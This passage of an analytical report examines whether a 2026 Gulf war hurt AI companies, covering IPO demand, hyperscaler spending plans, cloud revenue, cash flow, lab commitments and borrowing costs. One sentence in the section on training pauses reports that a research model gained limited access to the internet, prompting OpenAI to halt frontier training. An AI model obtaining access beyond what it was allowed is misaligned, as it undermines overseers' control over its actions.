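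The listings only partly support the split forecast. In the autumn, a lab succeeded where data center and power companies failed. But SK Hynix and Cerebras both raised large sums, and Olson's division counts chipmakers as infrastructure. In the spring, when the war weighed most on the market, power infrastructure companies were among those investors were most willing to buy. The split among listings appeared months later, and valuations explain it better than fuel costs or lost Gulf money do.

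The canceled listings were also small. Oura, Holtec, Firmus and AirTrunk had hoped to raise roughly $10 billion in total, while SpaceX, SK Hynix and Anthropic raised $183 billion. The cancellations had little effect on the AI industry as a whole, but they were serious for a company like Firmus, which still had to build more than 95% of its planned capacity.

### Did the IPOs need Gulf buyers?

An anchor investor agrees in advance to buy a large share of an offering, which reassures other investors. In April, Epoch AI cited a leaked 2025 memo as evidence that Gulf money mattered to the labs. In the memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of a "truly giant amount of capital in the Middle East", which he put at $100 billion or more. He wanted access to it despite moral reservations about enriching dictators.

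Seven technology companies, not Gulf funds, came closest to anchoring Anthropic's IPO. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), they agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in a separate private sale, on condition that the IPO went ahead. Nvidia alone planned to buy about $10 billion. Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips, so part of the money may return to Nvidia as orders. People who hold the fragility view worry about this kind of circular financing.

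The Abu Dhabi investor MGX bought shares in Anthropic's IPO. In *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts MGX among the main beneficiaries because its earlier stake rose in value. There appears to be no published breakdown of how much Gulf funds ordered in this IPO or in SpaceX's.

Anthropic could probably have sold its shares without Gulf funds, judging by the size of the order book. Investors ordered about $386 billion of shares, six times the original offering of $64.4 billion. If Gulf funds had ordered $53.9 billion of that, as much as they invested in all industries in the first half of the year, and then withdrawn, the remaining orders would still have covered the original offering five times. Investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction, so real demand was lower, but probably still far more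 than enough.

Gulf money mattered more before the IPOs. MGX had helped fund both labs' private rounds earlier in the year. With so much private money available, neither lab had to go public in March, when investors were most worried about the war.

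## Did hyperscalers fare worse than AI labs?

AI labs grew much faster than hyperscalers in 2026, but the war does not seem to have held the hyperscalers back. By late October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had all raised their spending plans for the year above prewar levels. Cloud revenue, which comes largely from renting out computing power, was growing faster at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft than in the spring. This spending used up most of the hyperscalers' spare cash, and investors began to favor companies that could still pay for it themselves. As a result, investors distinguished more among the hyperscalers than between hyperscalers and labs.

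### Spending plans and cloud revenue

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. The table's spending plans come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), an investor's blog post in which Microsoft's plan for January is an estimate. Amazon's results are from D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026), and Alphabet's are from EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Microsoft's are from 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese news report, and Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026). Meta's cash flow is from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

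| Company | 2026 capital expenditure planned before the war | Planned in late October | Cloud revenue, July–September, and growth over a year | Free cash flow | Shares after the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $46.0 billion, +39% | −$42.4 billion, year to September | −7%, 29 October, after hours |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $30.7 billion, +103% | −$9.1 billion, July–September | −12.6%, 29 October |
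| Microsoft | about $140 billion | $170 billion | $33.2 billion, +48% (Azure) | Positive | +2.5%, 28 October, after hours |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | – | −$2.1 billion, July–September | Reports differ |

Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) reports that Meta's shares rose after its results, while Herrera writes that they fell because of negative cash flow. The price may have moved both ways within a day.

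At the midpoints of their ranges, the four companies' spending plans rose from $645 billion to $730 billion, or 13%. Without Microsoft, whose earlier figure is an estimate, the increase is 11%. The new total is almost double the $383 billion they spent in 2025. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a July FactSet estimate of about $800 billion for the hyperscalers, including finance leases and customers' prepayments.

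The split forecast implied that hyperscalers would build more slowly. Of the four companies, only Microsoft cut its spending plan between July and October, from $175 billion to $170 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed low spending in the third quarter to other companies delivering computing capacity late. If the war affected the four companies' results, it most likely did so through these delays, because suppliers may have lacked circuit boards or other materials from the Gulf. But scarce memory or slow grid connections could equally have caused the delays, and the cut was less than 3% of Microsoft's plan.

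Cloud revenue grew faster with each quarter of the war. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, grew 28% in the first quarter, 37% in the second and 39% in the third, its fastest rate in nearly five years. Growth at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rose from 43% in the second quarter to 48% in the third. Google Cloud grew 82% in the second quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and 103% in the third.

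The infrastructure business, which Olson thought was the most exposed, was therefore the strongest part of these companies. Alphabet's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter. Amazon's revenue outside AWS grew about 6%, partly because its Prime Day sale fell in an earlier quarter than in 2025. Microsoft's revenue from devices and consumer products fell 3%, according to *FY27 Q1*, its results for the quarter.

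Profit margins also suggest that rising costs were not squeezing data center owners. Google Cloud earned $11.1 billion in operating profit on $30.7 billion of revenue, a margin of 36%. A year earlier it had earned $3.6 billion on about $15.1 billion, or 24%. If the cost of power, chips or buildings had risen faster than Google could raise its prices, the margin would have shrunk. Google's margin doesn't prove that the rest of the industry did as well, and Google has an advantage over some competitors because it designs many of its own chips.

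Alphabet pays for much of its construction with advertising revenue, and growth in its search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% and then 12%. Google's chief business officer blamed lower advertising income from AI Mode, the search engine's chatbot-like version, according to EconoTimes. The war could also have contributed indirectly, because expensive fuel leaves consumers with less to spend and advertisers may then cut their budgets. But Meta's advertising revenue grew 26% in the third quarter, so the advertising market as a whole was not weak.

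### Why free cash flow fell

The clearest deterioration was in free cash flow. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies together had $62 billion left after capital expenditure in the 12 months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon had a shortfall of $42 billion, so the other three still had about $105 billion between them.

Energy costs explain very little of this, though it might look like the damage that Olson predicted. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter, and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, up from about $24 billion a year earlier. A company with 10 gigawatts of data centers would spend about $6 billion a year on electricity, at Epoch AI's estimate of $0.6 billion per gigawatt. If its power price rose by 11%, as the EIA expects American wholesale prices to do in 2026, it would pay about $165 million more a quarter.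 Alphabet's quarterly capital expenditure rose by more than 160 times that amount.

The timing fits a trend that began before the war. Epoch AI's extrapolation showed capital expenditure overtaking cash flow around the third quarter, except at Microsoft. In that quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent more than their operations brought in, while Microsoft did not. Hood expects Microsoft's free cash flow to stay positive through the fiscal year ending in June 2027.

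Meta's profit also fell for reasons unrelated to energy. Its revenue rose 26% but its costs rose 68%, so operating income fell 37% to $13 billion (Meta, 2026). In *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, Gerut (2026) attributes the drop to billions of dollars in legal settlements as well as spending on AI.

None of the companies plans to cut spending in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four could together spend a trillion dollars, unless the AI industry deliberately slows its development. He does not list the war among the obstacles.

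### Nvidia's customers

Olson called Nvidia perhaps the most exposed company because it depends on the hyperscalers' orders, but the planned spending of four of its largest customers has risen by about $85 billion since January.

Part of the extra money goes to buildings rather than to the kind of equipment Nvidia sells. Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter technical infrastructure investment on servers and networking equipment. If the other three companies split their spending the same way, the increase would add about $55 billion to demand for this equipment. Higher memory prices would absorb some of that, so the number of chips would rise by less than the spending.

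Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year. At that pace, Amazon would need about 11 days to install 70,000 chips, the number in the Gulf sale that Olson thought was in doubt.

Not all of those chips are Nvidia's, because Amazon also designs its own. Alphabet does too, and it has begun selling complete systems built on its chips to other companies. Stocking up for those sales contributed to Alphabet's negative cash flow in the third quarter. Nvidia could therefore lose orders to its own customers even while total spending grows.

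The supply side did not hold Nvidia back in the way Olson feared either, because TSMC kept its plants busier than before the war.

### The labs' revenue, losses and commitments

The labs kept their customers, as Olson expected. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from about $44 billion in early March to $105 billion in August. No hyperscaler's cloud business grew nearly as fast, but that was also true before the war.

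Hyperscalers fared better than AI labs by profit. Microsoft earned $36.6 billion in the third quarter and Amazon earned $20.7 billion. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, although much of that came from a single charge.

OpenAI's losses are harder to judge because its IPO filing was still confidential. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, recorded a loss of $3.1 billion on its investment in the third quarter of 2025 and a gain of $0.2 billion a year later. These figures can also reflect changes in the value or size of Microsoft's stake, so the gain does not mean OpenAI made a profit.

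Like the hyperscalers, the labs have committed to large future payments. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations that include leases yet to begin. Together, these are about twice its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's commitments of roughly $800 billion are 17 times its annualized second-quarter revenue, or 12 times using Forlini's lower figure of $567 billion.

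Anthropic is growing so fast that these ratios may soon look less extreme, and many of the payments aren't due for years. But if the war or anything else caused demand for AI to stall, Anthropic would have far more trouble than Alphabet meeting its obligations, because it has no other large business like Alphabet's advertising that could help cover them.

Some of Anthropic's commitments are also future income for the hyperscalers. According to Herrera, Anthropic has to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages $6.8 billion a year, about 5% of Azure's current annualized revenue. Such ties make it less likely that either group will fare much better than the other for long.

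Microsoft's results also bear on Kedrosky's claim that the price of AI models was in a death spiral. Microsoft's management reported that high-quality models were selling for more per token than it had expected, according to 格隆汇. Hood said customers still wanted more computing power than the company could supply.

### Did the labs postpone training?

Olson's argument implies that the labs could save energy and money by delaying their next models, but they did not obviously do so. Anthropic had introduced Claude Opus 5.5 by September and released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was in use by October, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed by mid-November, when Epoch AI compared it with Anthropic's new model. Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, between July and September.

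OpenAI interrupted training, but not to save energy or money. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). No lab appears to have publicly blamed a delay on fuel prices, a lack of money or the war.

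Labs start work on a model months before they release it, so the models released in the spring may not reflect any decisions made after February. But Olson describes training runs that last weeks or months, so if the labs had started no new runs from March on, a gap in releases should have appeared by the autumn. A lab might still have trained a smaller model than it wanted, or postponed one it had never announced.

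The labs had no need to delay new models, since investors kept funding them and customers kept buying. Anthropic even paid extra for short-term computing power in the third quarter, which a company trying to save money during a crisis would have avoided. The releases therefore do not show whether a lab could survive for a year on its existing models.

### From the oil price to the cost of borrowing

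The hyperscalers' shrinking cash flow makes them more dependent on lenders, so the war can hurt them by raising inflation and interest rates even if their power stays cheap. The European Central Bank postponed planned rate cuts on 19 March and raised its inflation forecast. The US Federal Reserve raised rates by a quarter point in September and held them steady on 28 October, but investors were still betting on another increase in December, according to EconoTimes.

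Before the war, investors had hoped for lower American interest rates. Suppose that without the war the Federal Reserve would have cut rates by half a percentage point and not raised them in September, and that the full difference of 0.75 points was added to the interest rate on new corporate bonds. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, so they would pay about $2.3 billion a year more in interest. That is 0.3% of the $730 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend.

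Even this probably overstates what the war cost them, since long-term bond yields often move less than the central bank's rate. The AI boom may also have kept rates up by itself, because companies that borrow and spend hundreds of billions of dollars add to demand for capital, labor and equipment. A central bank has less reason to cut rates while such spending supports the economy.

Bonds are only part of the financing. Meta owns 20% of two data center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are together expected to cost $41 billion. Meta contributes $8.2 billion, other investors arrange the remaining $32.8 billion, and Meta rents the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. If those investors borrowed all of their share, each half percentage point of interest would cost $164 million a year, and their contracts with Meta would determine who pays it.

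Alphabet raised money by selling shares instead. In June it announced an $84.8 billion sale, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. The sale was larger than SpaceX's record IPO the same month. Companies pay no interest on shares, so selling them protects a company from higher rates, but existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the business.

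Alphabet will probably need more outside money. Gerut puts its expected capital expenditure in 2027 at $300 billion. If its operations kept bringing in cash at the third quarter's rate, about $169 billion a year, it would be $131 billion short. Growth at Google Cloud should reduce the gap. Even on the full $131 billion, an extra half percentage point of interest would cost about $650 million a year, less than Alphabet's operating profit for one week. Alphabet would be hurt far more if investors refused to provide the money than if they charged somewhat more for it.

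Labs are more exposed to borrowing costs than the largest hyperscalers. In Anthropic's August chip financing, lenders charged 2.75 percentage points more on the debt that Broadcom did not protect than on most of the protected debt. That difference is several times the rise in rates that the war might explain. It suggests that lenders worried much more about Anthropic itself than about the general level of interest rates, although the two loans may also have differed in other terms.

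### The judgments of the IMF and the Bank of England

In July the IMF forecast world growth of 3% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, and judged that AI-driven demand was offsetting part of the damage from the wartime loss of oil. That does not show how much more companies might have spent on AI without the war. But it makes it unlikely that the war had already stopped the AI boom, because a stalled boom could not have supported growth.

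In late November the Bank of England warned in its Financial Stability Report that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. Share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls, and they depended on AI earning the profits investors expected.

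Reuters attributes these weaknesses to the amount of debt, the way companies arrange it and the price of shares. All of them could exist without a war. The Bank had drawn a closer connection in March, when its policy committee thought the war might increase existing worries about AI companies' debts. The two assessments are consistent with the war being one possible trigger for a crisis whose main causes lie in AI finance.

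This gives the fragility view some support, because an official institution now describes the same linked risks as Wong and Warzel did in March. But the Bank's warning is about what might happen, and doesn't show that it has begun. The companies the Bank was worried about were issuing more than twice as many bonds as in 2025, so lenders had not shut them out.

### Cash, debt and growth

In late October, investors drew a line between AI companies that Olson had put on the same side. They rewarded Microsoft and Oracle for showing that they could pay for their AI plans without constantly asking investors for money, and punished Alphabet for using up its cash, according to Reuters' *Cash is king as investors draw new battle lines* (2026). The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide among the biggest spenders.

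Oracle was a surprising winner, given that S&P downgraded it in July. Investors seem to have responded to a change in how Oracle expected to fund itself, since three months is too short for a heavily indebted company to become cash-rich. The reaction therefore depended more on how much new money each company seemed likely to need than on whether it had cash or debt.

Alphabet is also an odd example of a weak company, because it had $40.6 billion of operating profit in the quarter. Its shares fell partly because search grew more slowly than analysts had expected. It also reported an $8.7 billion paper loss on its investments in other companies. The analyst Luke Lango linked this loss to SpaceX, while *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026) names both SpaceX and Anthropic. Lango dismissed the loss as "accounting noise" and thought investors were punishing Alphabet for relying on its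 shareholders' money. He thought Alphabet had no trouble finding customers but had difficulty paying for its expansion.

Investors seem to have tolerated a need for outside money where they expected very fast growth, and to have minded it in a large company whose main business was slowing. Anthropic lost money, owed far more in future payments than it earned and needed to raise a large sum from the public, yet its IPO, three weeks after Alphabet's fall, drew far more orders than it could fill. A simple preference for companies that fund themselves would not explain that demand.

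This explains the results better than Olson's division does, but it was devised after they were known. With only six or seven large companies, several rules can separate the winners from the losers. Size, the share of revenue from advertising and the date of the last share sale might separate them almost as well. A fall in Anthropic's share price, or another quarter of strong search growth at Google, could change the grouping.

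### Why nine months of results cannot isolate the war

The four hyperscalers' spending plans rose 13% after January, but nobody can observe how much they would have risen without the war. Demand for AI may account for the whole increase, with no effect from the war. Alternatively, demand might have raised the plans by 20% without the war, which then cut that higher total by 6%, also leaving an increase of about 13%.

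A shortage of computing power makes the war's effect on demand even harder to see in revenue. Jassy said that customers were taking up AWS's new capacity almost as fast as the company could install it. If a cloud provider had 100 units of computing power and customers wanted 130, the war could reduce demand to 115 and the provider would still sell all 100 and report the same revenue. Revenue would fall only if demand dropped below 100 or the provider had to lower its prices.

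Comparing quarters helps little because companies have published results for only two full quarters of the war. Brent fell from an average of about $103 a barrel in the second quarter to $96 in the third, while Alphabet's free cash flow fell from negative $5.9 billion to negative $9.1 billion. That counts against a strong and immediate effect of oil prices, but two quarters are too few to rule out a weaker or slower one.

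The war's effects on this industry will probably be delayed. Fixed-price power contracts and fixed-rate bonds postpone higher costs, and a data center that opens in 2026 was planned before the war. If a company became more cautious in September, the change might not appear until its 2027 spending. Plans announced so far don't suggest more caution, though companies can revise them.

Two other comparisons would give better evidence. If expensive fuel holds back construction, companies should cancel more projects in Europe and in Asian countries that import gas than in the United States, where gas stayed cheap. Researchers could also use daily share prices, which provide far more observations than quarterly accounts. They could check whether hyperscalers' shares fell further than software companies' shares on days of bad news from the Gulf, such as the collapse of the ceasefire on 8 July or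 the pipeline attack on 10 September, and recovered more when the news improved. Share prices would measure how investors expected the war to affect the companies, which may differ from its actual effect.
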